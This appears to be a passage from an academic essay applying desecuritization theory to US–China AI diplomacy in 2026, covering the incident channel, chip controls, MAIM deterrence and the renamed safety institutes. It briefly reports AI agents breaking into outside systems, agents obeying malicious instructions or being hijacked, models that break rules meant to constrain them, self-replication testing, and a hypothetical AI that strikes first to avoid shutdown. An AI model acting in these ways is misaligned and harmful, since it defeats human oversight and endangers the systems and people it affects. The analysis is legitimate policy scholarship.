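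When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two presidents agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The phrase echoes nuclear arms control, where strategic stability means that neither side has reason to strike first. They also agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* by Tsinghua CISS, a Beijing research center. Analysts on neither side saw this as a settlement. In *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, expected later meetings to manage tensions and limit risks without resolving the core conflicts.

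The first session took place in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's Commerce Ministry as saying that the two sides held it within their regular trade consultations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who run those consultations, chaired it. The choice of officials is especially interesting for Wæver's purposes because the governments gave AI to the people who negotiate tariffs, when they could have given it to their defense ministries or intelligence services.

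At the Washington summit that followed, the presidents agreed to set up the incident channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications and that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

Bessent described the plans in a speech in New York on November 10. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two countries would keep competing over AI but had to work together to reduce its risks and avoid misunderstandings. He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But the plans included no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

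Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should constructively manage the differences they could not resolve for now and prevent escalation. This position is close to Wæver's premise about the East–West conflict. The presidents also agreed to draw up an action plan for strategic stability.

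The most striking result of the meeting is also the least certain, because the American and Chinese accounts of it differ. On November 20, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both his statement and the account from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi said that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xinhua's account is broader and doesn't mention weapons. It also presents the matter as Xi's proposal, without saying that Trump agreed.

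No written statement from the talks contains the military understanding, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* from VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. The understanding also leaves unclear whether a commander could approve an entire operation or would have to confirm each strike, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* observes. If Bessent reported it accurately, it goes well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the older Lima commitment is firmer because it rests on two official texts, while the Shenzhen understanding rests on one official's interview.

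The next session of the dialogue was due in November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a November 21 report by the Taiwanese outlet udn, gave the date as November 27. Neither government appears to have announced holding the session by early December, though they may have held it quietly or postponed it. The presidents were due to meet for a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit in Florida.

The public record is therefore good evidence of recognition but weaker evidence of anything else. In early December, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said the United States sought neither the "strangulation of China" nor regime change. He also said Washington insisted on a favorable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). Wæver would have seen no contradiction here, because a state can assure a rival that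 it will not destroy it while trying to stay stronger, at least as long as the rival can live with being weaker.

The two governments describe the relationship slightly differently. The White House's version of the May formula is based on "fairness and reciprocity", while a Chinese spokesperson in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) puts "respect" before those two words. Beijing seems to care more than Washington about having the recognition spelled out, but one missing word in a fact sheet is weak evidence, and Colby himself told the Nixon Foundation audience that taking China seriously was "a mark of respect".

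### Two names for one dialogue

The governments do not agree on what to call the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence", or SI, and his officials speak of a Super Intelligence Dialogue. China's foreign ministry calls the talks the China–US AI Dialogue. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* finds the two governments' accounts of the September agreement similar in substance, except that the White House also claimed the leaders had agreed to use its term. VOA now writes "SI" too, explaining in parentheses that most people call it AI.

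After the Cold War, Wæver argued that the great powers could avoid conflict without agreeing on one definition of Europe, as long as each power's idea of Europe left room for the others'. France, Germany and Russia could then each recognize itself in the continent. Hansen sees the same attitude in détente, because in both, each side accommodates the other's picture of itself and doesn't impose its own.

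By this standard, the two names are mostly harmless, because each government can tell its own public that the dialogue is about what it cares about. For Trump that is a powerful future technology in which the United States leads, and for Beijing it is a technology that should benefit everyone and be governed by rules made at the United Nations. The White House was a bit less accommodating when it claimed that Xi had accepted its term, but Beijing has simply kept writing "AI".

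The channel is for "AI incidents", but nobody has publicly defined the term. The investor Stephen Wu asked in the Straits Times report whether it covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. If American officials think of an incident as an accident with a frontier model, and Chinese officials include anything that threatens social stability, each side will sometimes expect a call that the other sees no reason to make. The two sides need a shared definition, just as the US and Soviet navies needed shared signals in 1972 despite having very different ideas about who should control the seas.

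VOA asked several American specialists what the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and then a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic damage, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents and unexpected behavior in research from deliberate attacks, and thought any incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

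An AI channel could work much as the naval agreement did, by giving both governments a way to treat an alarming event as an accident. It could matter soon. In 2026, AI agents from the American company OpenAI broke into outside systems, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the Straits Times report, asked how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that a similar incident between them was not a deliberate attack. Without a channel, officials in the hacked country would have to guess, and the rivalry would make them more likely to assume it was deliberate.

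This will be harder than it was for the navies, because a captain can see and identify a ship that cuts across his bow, while an AI agent may leave no reliable sign of who runs it. Even the company running it may notice the problem only after others have. Triolo adds that how long the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. To explain an accident convincingly, a government might have to reveal what its most advanced systems can do.

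### The chip rule and the moving balance

On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips. The measures cover chips in data centers outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power without importing chips. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, that rented computing abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%. The measures threaten both sources and could have a large effect, depending on enforcement.

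Change through stabilization can occur even while the two sides keep or add exceptional measures. In the original case, détente, the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc throughout the 1970s through a committee known as CoCom, and both superpowers went on adding warheads. Détente took some dealings out of emergency politics and left others in it. The export control that Washington added in the week of the summit is therefore compatible with this form of desecuritization, as long as the rest of the relationship remains stable.

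So far it has held. China's Commerce Ministry complained that the restrictions violated the presidents' understandings and warned of unspecified countermeasures. But Xi met Trump anyway, and on November 24 the ministry extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, which American manufacturers need for chips and military equipment. Letting the pause expire would have been an easy way to retaliate. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, described the matter as a government would describe a dispute within a working relationship, saying that Beijing recognized that American agencies have different practices and was showing "some patience" while Washington made up its mind.

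A government may also emphasize stability because it wants to gain time. *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, interpreted Xi's emphasis on strategic stability in May as an attempt to extend the trade truce and win China more time and strategic space. Xi also has domestic reasons to want calm before a leadership congress in 2027. If these motives are the whole explanation, the two countries have only a truce, which will end when one side no longer needs it. Wæver's argument allows for such motives, since détente also began partly because both superpowers had other problems. But it requires the assurances to hold after the problems that prompted them ease, and nobody can know yet whether they will.

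The more serious difficulty is that AI lacks a stable structure. Nuclear deterrence gave the superpowers a balance that neither could easily upset. In AI, the balance changes with each new generation of chips and models, and both governments are trying to change it. Chris McGuire, a former official at the National Security Council, told a panel that the United States is ahead but that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him room to approve the talks. These remarks suggest that each government can be calm because it expects the balance to move in its favor. They cannot both be right, and the one that is wrong will presumably learn this when a new model is released.

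Stability may have other sources. The two countries still deter each other with nuclear weapons, and each can badly damage the other's economy, the United States through chips and tariffs and China through minerals. This mutual dependence probably explains the restraint of November 2026 better than anything in AI itself. But this balance is economic, and a government that expected AI to give it a decisive military advantage might accept the economic damage.

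### Two moves in one interview

In the CNBC interview in which he announced the understanding on military AI, Bessent presented China as a partner in controlling AI and Chinese AI as a threat. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that he also defended the race, arguing that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. He insisted that cooperation on military safeguards would not stop either country from seeking an advantage.

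Jonathan Luke Austin and Philippe Beaulieu-Brossard's *(De)securitisation dilemmas* (2018) offers a theory of this kind of behavior. It argues that securitization and desecuritization often happen at the same time, though scholars had tended to treat them as successive stages. In his speeches after September 11, for example, President Bush declared war on the terrorists and insisted that Islam was not the enemy. This insistence was partly a way to make the war acceptable.

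This could be a problem for Hansen's typology. If actors always securitize and desecuritize together, an analyst who classifies the US–China talks as stabilization may be describing only the cooperative part of a single policy. The classification would then depend more on what the analyst chose to examine than on the relationship itself.

I don't think the objection goes that far, and a modest answer is available in the typology itself.

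The objection has less force if the classification applies to a particular issue rather than the whole relationship. The handling of AI accidents and the exchange of testing methods have begun to move out of security, while the November rule made China's access to computing power even more of a security issue. Détente was similarly divided, with one set of rules for ships that met at sea and another for the export of computers.

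One problem with this answer is that the two parts may depend on each other. If Chan is right, Trump can approve talks because he believes the United States is ahead, and export controls help keep it there. Tough chip rules may also keep critics in Washington from calling the talks weak. So the controls that reassure Washington enough to talk give Beijing a reason for alarm. This falls short of Wæver's idea, which required mutual assurance. The talks are best described as partial stabilization on terms more comfortable for Washington than for Beijing.

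### Stability through threats

Governments could also try to make the rivalry safer through deterrence, which means threatening a rival with harm to persuade it to hold back. The best-known proposal for AI comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI and later became Meta's chief AI officer. They call their proposal *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

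The reasoning is that a state with a large lead in superintelligent AI might dominate all others, and that a state that lost control of such a system might endanger everyone, including itself. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop any project that looks likely to reach superintelligence first. They could begin with espionage and covert sabotage, move on to cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply, and bomb the data centers as a last resort. A state that expects this response should hesitate to attempt such a project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this already describes the strategic situation, and they suggest ways to keep it stable, such as making the steps of escalation clear and building data centers far from cities.

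MAIM might well prevent a reckless bid for dominance, but it would not desecuritize AI. It works only while each government treats the other's largest AI projects as a possible threat to its survival and stays ready to attack them. Hansen notes that German Social Democrats used the word "détente" as a counter-concept to "deterrence" to change how people thought about the parties and the conflict. Deterrence requires officials to keep reminding each other of the threat, which officials pursuing détente hope to discuss less often.

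Still, the two are compatible. Détente rested on the stable structure that nuclear deterrence supplied. AI lacks such a structure, and MAIM could in principle supply one. Whether it could in practice depends on how clearly each side can see what the other is doing. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and a state can threaten to retaliate afterward. Under MAIM, a state has to sabotage its rival's project before it succeeds, so it must judge when an ordinary-looking training run has become a bid for dominance. A nervous government could make that judgment too early, and its rival, knowing this, would have a reason to hide its work.

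MAIM would also make the incident channel less credible. The channel is useful if Washington can tell Beijing that an intrusion into a Chinese data center was an accident and Beijing believes it. But if both governments also keep covert sabotage ready as a deterrent, Beijing would have reason to doubt that explanation, because a saboteur would give the same one. The two governments might avoid this problem by agreeing on which facilities are off limits, much as captains in 1972 agreed not to simulate attacks.

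### Whom stability protects

Change through stabilization has always faced the objection that it protects whoever is in power. Wæver knew that critics could call him "status quo oriented" for respecting the security interests of the other side's rulers. In the 1980s he advised Western governments not to support opposition movements in the East directly, and he thought countries would harm détente if they left their alliances unilaterally. Hansen calls some of this conservative. She adds that the immediate and medium-term consequences of accepting an illegitimate regime may be hard to justify, even for someone who does so only for strategic reasons.

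In the AI talks, the objection applies first to the two governments. Trump, Xi and the Russian president held a summit in Shenzhen on the same day as the November meeting. Critics called it "Yalta 2.0", after the 1945 conference at which great powers settled the future of other people's countries. China's ambassador to South Korea rejected the label and called it a peace summit, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese envoy warns US-Korea alliance shouldn't become 'tool' against China* (2026). The comparison is about much more than AI, but it reflects a reasonable worry that an understanding between great powers will suit them better than the people and countries they leave out.

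The companies that build the most advanced models also stand to benefit. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, though he also said people had to be careful with it. A dialogue in which the two countries exchange testing methods and report accidents fits this position because it addresses some of the hazards without limiting the pace of development. Anyone who thinks the pace is the main danger will see the talks as making the race more comfortable. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and the talks bring neither closer.

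Wæver argued in his defense that stability opens space for change that nobody controls. Détente offers him some support, since the governments that signed the Helsinki Final Act did not expect their own citizens to form groups around it. Hansen leaves open whether détente can do more than push a conflict into the background and, if it can, whether everyone would welcome the result.

That defense is harder to use for the AI talks at present. Dissidents could quote the Helsinki Final Act because their governments had signed it and newspapers had printed it. The terms of the incident channel are not public, if they exist at all, and the understanding on military AI is known only from an interview. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If the governments agreed on such requirements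 and published them, a Chinese engineer or an American legislator could ask whether a particular model's developer had met them.

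## Replacement of one threat by another

A threat can also leave a government's security agenda because another threat has taken its place. Hansen calls this replacement in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*. The old enemy only has to matter less than the new threat. Unlike détente, replacement doesn't require anyone to reassure the old enemy or recognize it as legitimate.

In AI politics, one threat could replace another in two obvious ways, which would have opposite effects. Fear of China or of criminals could replace the concern that AI systems are themselves unsafe. Alternatively, the United States and China could come to fear a shared danger instead of each other.

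### How Turkey's threats changed

Hansen's main cases both come from Turkey. In the 1990s Turkish governments blamed Syria and Iran for Kurdish separatism and political Islam at home, and in 1998 Turkey threatened Syria with war. Relations with both countries then improved. Aras and Polat mostly credit democratization and the process of joining the European Union, which allowed policymakers to treat disputes they had once dramatized as normal politics. Hansen counts the case as replacement because northern Iraq, where Kurds governed their own region, was becoming a security issue for Turkey in the same years. Turkey's parliament authorized military operations there in October 2007, and ground troops entered in February 2008.

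This could be a coincidence, since Aras and Polat's explanation would work equally well if northern Iraq had stayed quiet. Hansen's other example comes from Pinar Bilgin, who connects the old and new threats more closely. Turkey became a candidate for EU membership in 1999, and many scholars attributed its later reforms to the government no longer treating certain issues as matters of security. Bilgin thinks the reforms became possible because people outside the government started using security language. They described other problems as threats to Turkey's future, and EU membership as the solution. If replacement works this way, the old issue may stay off the security agenda only while people keep fearing the new threat.

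Turkey's list of threats soon changed again. From about 2008 the government gradually began to treat Iraq's Kurdish regional government as a partner, and Syria became an enemy once more after civil war broke out there in 2011. Relations with the Iraqi Kurds improved unevenly. In *(De)securitizing Kurdish Politics in Iraq*, Castillo Quiñones and Echeverria Vicente (2024) describe Turkey and Iraq making securitizing and desecuritizing moves toward the Kurdish region at the same time, and dispute the usual account of gradual normalization since 1991.

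A security agenda can include several threats at once, so adding a new one doesn't prove that an old one has been removed. Calling a change replacement requires evidence that the government stopped giving the old issue exceptional treatment, and preferably that it did so because of the new one.

### Behnke's argument that a new enemy must follow

Most scholars would accept that replacement sometimes happens. Andreas Behnke thinks it has to. Behnke (2015), in *‘Postmodernising’ Security*, sets out the premises, which he takes largely from Schmitt:

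1. Every state is the state of some community, and a community exists only through Schmitt's distinction between friend and enemy, which separates insiders from outsiders.
2. Neither nature nor history settles where the line runs. Someone has to decide, and the decision is ultimately arbitrary.
3. People can contest an arbitrary decision, but a sovereign stays sovereign only while its definition of the community remains undisputed.
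4. Communities with other identities show that the line could have run elsewhere, so their difference is already a threat.
5. Security policy is how a state keeps drawing the line, and therefore how it keeps itself in existence as a state.

Behnke's *No way out* (2006) was a reply to Claudia Aradau, who had looked for a politics of emancipation beyond the reach of sovereign authority. He thought she underestimated how far security makes politics possible. In the passage Hansen quotes, Behnke predicted that once a threat no longer stirs people's imagination, a more powerful one will replace it.

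An enemy in Schmitt's sense need not be evil, and trading with him may even be profitable. He is also an equal, unlike a *foe*, someone to convert or annihilate. Behnke's argument is therefore consistent with Trump and Xi holding summits, signing trade deals and recognizing each other's interests.

An obvious objection to Behnke's argument is that members of the European Union no longer treat one another as enemies. Behnke replies that enmity is a limiting condition, meaning that war remains the outermost possibility between states whatever their day-to-day relations. This answers the objection but weakens his conclusion, because we cannot infer from an outermost possibility whether a new threat will appear when an old one fades, or how soon. Behnke also says that the most mundane administrative routines reproduce the line between insiders and outsiders. A state could then presumably maintain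 that line with passports and voter rolls, without any dramatic threat. To show that a state needs a new enemy as well as a boundary, he would have to show that these routines are not enough.

Hansen replies from within Behnke's own tradition. Behnke had cited post-structuralists, who study how language creates identities, as allies of Schmitt. Hansen points out that some of them, including David Campbell and R. B. J. Walker, stress how hard it is to escape the opposition of self and other but also see possibilities for doing so. Walker doubts that people can draw a clean line around themselves in the way Schmitt assumes. Costas Constantinou looks for ways to talk about security that don't justify intervention by security experts. Hansen also notes that Behnke himself, in earlier work, called for a move beyond the "logic of the Fortress". These examples show that one can accept much of what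 Behnke says about identity and still reject the idea that one threat must replace another. They don't prove that a community can live without enemies, and Hansen doesn't claim that they do.

### New names for the safety institutes

The fear that rivalry will displace AI safety has some theoretical support. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI developers use a supposed arms race with China to justify weaker safety standards, particularly for military systems. They contrast this with the approach of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped develop the Hiroshima bomb and later worked on commercial nuclear power. Starr held that society has to decide how much risk it will tolerate, and suggested that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people. No government has agreed on such a limit for AI, and Khlaaf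 and Myers West complain that companies and AI safety organizations now set the limits themselves.

The nuclear power example also suggests that displacement isn't inevitable, since Starr developed his safety standards during an arms race with the Soviet Union. But those standards were for civilian power, and the plants that made American nuclear weapons had a much worse safety record, so rivalry may harm safety most in weapons production.

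A more recent test is the renaming of the British and American AI safety institutes. Both governments set up their institutes in November 2023 and dropped "safety" from the names in 2025.

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025. Its original aim was to keep Britain and humanity from being surprised by rapid advances in AI. Its testing priorities already included loss of control and misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. When ministers announced the new name, they emphasized weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and created a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. They also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said the work would not change.

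The institute's later work largely supports him. In April 2025 it released RepliBench, which tests for the skills an AI system would need to copy itself to other computers and keep running there. That July it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Both projects concern loss of control. The institute was still documenting such problems in 2026. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites one of its incident reports as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them.

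When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, it added work on criminal misuse and kept its work on unsafe systems. If anything, the new name moved AI risk closer to emergency politics, because it replaced a word associated with engineering standards with one associated with the police and the armed forces. Whether this matters depends on how much the institute continues to publish.

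The American case is closer to replacement. In late 2024 the US institute, part of the government's standards agency, worked with its British counterpart to test Anthropic and OpenAI models for abilities in biology, hacking and software development. On June 3, 2025, Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new mission did not mention loss of control by name, but it kept the testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks. The center would also assess adversaries' AI systems, including possible backdoors and foreign influence, and protect American companies from burdensome regulation abroad.

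The center's published work soon reflected the new mission. In September 2025 it released an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on the American models. The center also measured how often the models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's narratives. The finding about agents concerns safety, since an agent that obeys a stranger's instructions is dangerous whoever built it. Lutnick used the evaluation as an argument in the rivalry with China, warning against relying on foreign AI.

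Even so, the center kept working on American systems. Earlier that month it described helping OpenAI fix weaknesses that could have let an attacker take over a ChatGPT agent. The White House's July 2025 AI plan also called for research on controlling AI systems and understanding how they work.

The loss of staff may have mattered more than the name. According to Rendall and colleagues, the administration targeted all probationary federal employees for dismissal in early 2025, a group that included most of those working on AI, some of them on safety. But these cuts came months before the new name and affected the whole government, so competition with China can't explain them.

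Calling any of this desecuritization is also questionable, because replacement in Hansen's sense requires the old issue to have been a security issue, and American measures against the AI hazard were mostly ordinary policy. The main exception was Biden's reporting rule, which relied on a 1950 law for mobilizing industry in national emergencies. Trump revoked the order containing it in January 2025. For the most part, the rivalry took attention and staff from an ordinary policy, which may be bad for safety.

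### Bessent's shared dangers

The opposite change, in which a common enemy replaces the rival as the threat, may have begun in May 2026. During the Beijing summit, Bessent told CNBC that the two governments would set up a protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models* reports that Anthropic's Mythos had exposed serious flaws in widely used software, and that officials feared criminals or terrorists would use it to disrupt financial markets.

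In the same interview, Bessent called it "of utmost importance" to keep America's lead over China. He added that he didn't think there would be any talks on AI if China were ahead. His later statements were no softer:

- In June he named China getting ahead as America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to Seth (2026), in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*.
- In July he threatened sanctions against Chinese companies that covertly copied American models on an industrial scale, as Güldoğan (2026), in *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*, reported.
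- On September 8 he said, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* notes that the two governments were preparing talks on AI safety at the time.

Twelve days after the September remark, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the discussion did not cover chip export controls. In early October, Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, described the two countries as racing and "facing shared risks". That fairly describes the American position, which has added a second threat while keeping the first.

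Bessent may have exaggerated the threat from China for effect. The Straits Times suggests that he aimed his September remarks at Americans who oppose large data centers near their homes. The remarks are therefore weak evidence of what he privately believes, but better evidence that the threat from China was still useful, since he was using it to persuade these people to accept the data centers.

The administration also took more exceptional measures against China than against misuse, the shared threat that was supposed to take China's place. It used chip controls against China and threatened to put companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Apart from the June order against Anthropic, its measures against misuse were ordinary precautions. The Treasury helped the eleven largest American banks repair their software and planned to do the same with smaller ones. Yeni Şafak's *US balances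 AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports that Bessent also told a House committee about Project Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for what agencies learn about cybersecurity.

Reuters reported at the time of the May summit that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, which eased pressure on China. Bessent said he knew nothing about the approvals, and Reuters did not connect them with fear of terrorists. Washington could have approved the sales simply for the money.

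The evidence for uncontrolled AI agents as a shared enemy is even weaker. The alert system could cover them, but part of its purpose would be to keep either government from mistaking an uncontrolled agent for an attack by the other, so it would be most useful while each side still suspects the other.

### Whether the new threat works like the old one

Hansen suggests asking whether a replacement brings a qualitative change or only puts a different group in the enemy's place. Replacing China with terrorists would mostly do the second. In Behnke's terms, it could even make things harsher, because governments treat terrorists as foes with whom they don't negotiate. Bessent has used similar language for both threats. In May, the bad actors he described were non-state groups, but when he later told Congress that it mattered whether "the good guys or the bad guys" had AI, he was discussing China.

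Schmitt thought humanity as a whole could not have an enemy, at least on this planet, but Rendall and colleagues come close to describing one in an AI system that escapes control. In one possible standoff, people fear that a superintelligent AI will gain the upper hand, the AI expects people to shut it down, and each has a reason to strike first. The AI becomes a new enemy under the same logic of enmity. But they also trace the danger to training methods that reward what a system does without revealing why it does it, a problem an engineer can work on without regarding the system as an enemy.

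Wæver has a better example of a threat that changes the logic. He argues that the European Union defines itself against Europe's own past. Since 1950, politicians have justified integration by warning that European states could go to war with one another again. France and West Germany began by placing their coal and steel industries under a common authority, so that neither could easily arm against the other. The warning is still a securitization, but Hansen calls it a "responsible securitization", one that prevents many smaller ones. A politician who wants to inflame a border dispute, for example, has to answer the charge that such disputes led to the earlier wars.

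When a French minister warns of a return to Europe's past, France is one of the countries that might misbehave. Hansen thinks such a threat makes people examine their own conduct in a way that fear of another state may not. She also asks whether the past is enough like an enemy to hold a political community together. It may not be, because people who remember the wars die, and politicians can direct the story at neighbors by treating them as nations still stuck in Europe's past. Since 2022 the EU has also had a current adversary in Russia, which makes it harder to tell how much of its unity still comes from memory.

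### The race as the danger

In AI, the nearest equivalent is the claim that the race itself is the threat. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence would expose its participants to three dangers:

- **Being overtaken.** At most one country can win, and it may not be the one that started the race.
- **War.** A race would speed up military automation and leave less time for decisions in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so each side could misjudge the balance of power or expect to lose its deterrent, and attack first.
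- **Loss of control.** Building powerful AI without regard for safety is faster than building it safely. A race would therefore shorten the time for safety research, discourage cooperation on it and reward developers who loosen restraints.

They doubt that China or the United States would attack a nuclear-armed rival to stop AI work that still looks harmless, though they think this could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. Loss of control is the danger they most want scholars of international relations to take seriously.

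Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, who concluded in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of a US–China race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors probably believe the story, while others may be deliberately exaggerating the threat. Much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry.

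The race can be a fiction and still be one of the main dangers in the world if belief in it can lead to a real one. Rendall and colleagues say that China may feel compelled to race if the American account takes hold. This fits securitization theory, in which a claim that another country is a threat can lead both countries to behave as if it were.

The evidence that no full race is under way is decent but incomplete. Like The Wire China, Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is racing, and they note that the two countries lack the secrecy and controls of the nuclear arms race. They also note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip controls. Washington's new limits on rented computing power, announced the month after their paper appeared, weaken that point. China would also have reasons to hide a serious attempt to race.

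Aschenbrenner used the same hazard, loss of control over AI, to argue for racing. He argued that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to work on safety, while a country in a close race could not. His argument is the strongest reason to doubt that fear of losing control will calm the rivalry. Rendall and colleagues answer that the plan depends on China accepting an American lead without attacking and on Washington choosing to use that lead for safety, and they doubt both. The second doubt seems especially hard to answer, because a leader who believes the rival is catching up will always have a reason to delay the safety work.

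Describing the AI race as the threat replaces the threat from the rival country only if the speaker's own country has to change its behavior. Europe met this condition when it treated its own past as the threat, because the countries that had fought the wars accepted limits on themselves. The United States and China have no shared AI catastrophe to remember, and each can say that it races only because the other does. An American who says "the race is dangerous, so China must stop" is still describing China as the threat. Rendall and colleagues avoid this by asking the United States to improve safety both unilaterally and through cooperation.

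### Emergency powers after the rival has gone

If a common danger displaced the rivalry, governments might still keep the secrecy and special powers they had acquired and give a new reason for them. The years after September 11 support this worry. George W. Bush had called China a strategic competitor when he campaigned for president, but after the attacks the two governments cooperated against terrorism. In 2002 the United States designated a small Uyghur group, which China blamed for violence, as a terrorist organization. Tension between the two countries eased for some years. Meanwhile, Washington held prisoners at Guantánamo without trial, and Beijing later cited terrorism to justify mass detention in Xinjiang. The rivalry between the two countries also returned.

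A shared campaign against the misuse of AI could go the same way. Washington and Beijing may agree on keeping powerful models from "bad actors" but not on who those actors are, and China's government could include dissidents. Terrorists and criminals also never disappear, so no event would mark the end of the emergency. Khlaaf and Myers West also worry that talk of existential risk lets technologists make decisions that belong to elected governments. In Starr's view, a technologist in a democracy should measure the risk and leave the decision about it to others.

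Wæver would not rule out a common threat on these grounds. He thinks responsible people must sometimes securitize an issue to prevent something worse. Europe's past again offers some support for this view. The warning about war led to courts, committees and long negotiations over farm prices, with little secrecy and few emergency powers. This may be partly because the danger lay in how governments behaved toward each other, which they could regulate by treaty without searching for enemies.

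On this reasoning, accidents and uncontrolled agents are safer to treat as common threats than hostile groups are. After a plane crash, investigators try to find the cause, publish it and recommend repairs, usually without looking for an enemy. The US and Chinese governments could treat a runaway AI agent the same way, but they would have to let investigators from outside the security services see the evidence.

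## Rearticulation by settling the underlying dispute

Rearticulation addresses the dispute between two sides by offering a political solution to it. The side that felt threatened or wronged has to get something that answers its complaint, not just a friendlier tone. Change through stabilization, by contrast, leaves the dispute in place, and replacement gives at least one side something else to worry about.

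For AI, rearticulation would mean resolving the grievances Washington and Beijing have against each other. Hansen's two main examples in *Reconstructing desecuritisation* give some idea of how hard that is.

### Murmansk and Schleswig

The first example comes from Åtland, who studied a speech Gorbachev gave in the Arctic port of Murmansk in October 1987. In the speech, published in English as *Let the North of the globe, the Arctic, become a zone of peace* (1987), Gorbachev proposed a nuclear-free zone in northern Europe and limits on naval activity in the nearby seas. He also offered to open the Northern Sea Route, along Russia's Arctic coast, to foreign ships, and to work with other Arctic states on science and environmental protection.

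*"Murmansk Initiatives" by M. Gorbachev and Their Implementation in the Arctic Region* (Panikar, Sokolova and Vilken, 2026) uses Soviet foreign ministry files to trace what came of these proposals by 1990. The military proposals failed. The United States rejected them, the Nordic members of NATO were wary, and the Arctic states declined to send observers to a Soviet exercise in the Baltic in September 1988. The civilian proposals did much better. Scientists founded the International Arctic Science Committee, Finland proposed a conference on the Arctic environment that began a longer process, and Canada signed a cooperation agreement in 1989. Moscow also settled a dispute with Sweden over part of the Baltic Sea by leaving Sweden three quarters of the contested area.

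The Swedish agreement is the clearest case of rearticulation among these because the two countries had a definite dispute and ended it by drawing a boundary. The Murmansk initiative left in place the submarines that each side feared. Åtland argued, in Panikar and colleagues' summary, that Gorbachev's emphasis on civilian fields was also a means to military security. It had not achieved that in the Arctic by 1990. Hansen counts the initiative as part of a fundamental rearticulation because Gorbachev was recasting the whole East–West conflict at the time. This larger change probably did more to reduce fear of the submarines than anything he proposed in Murmansk.

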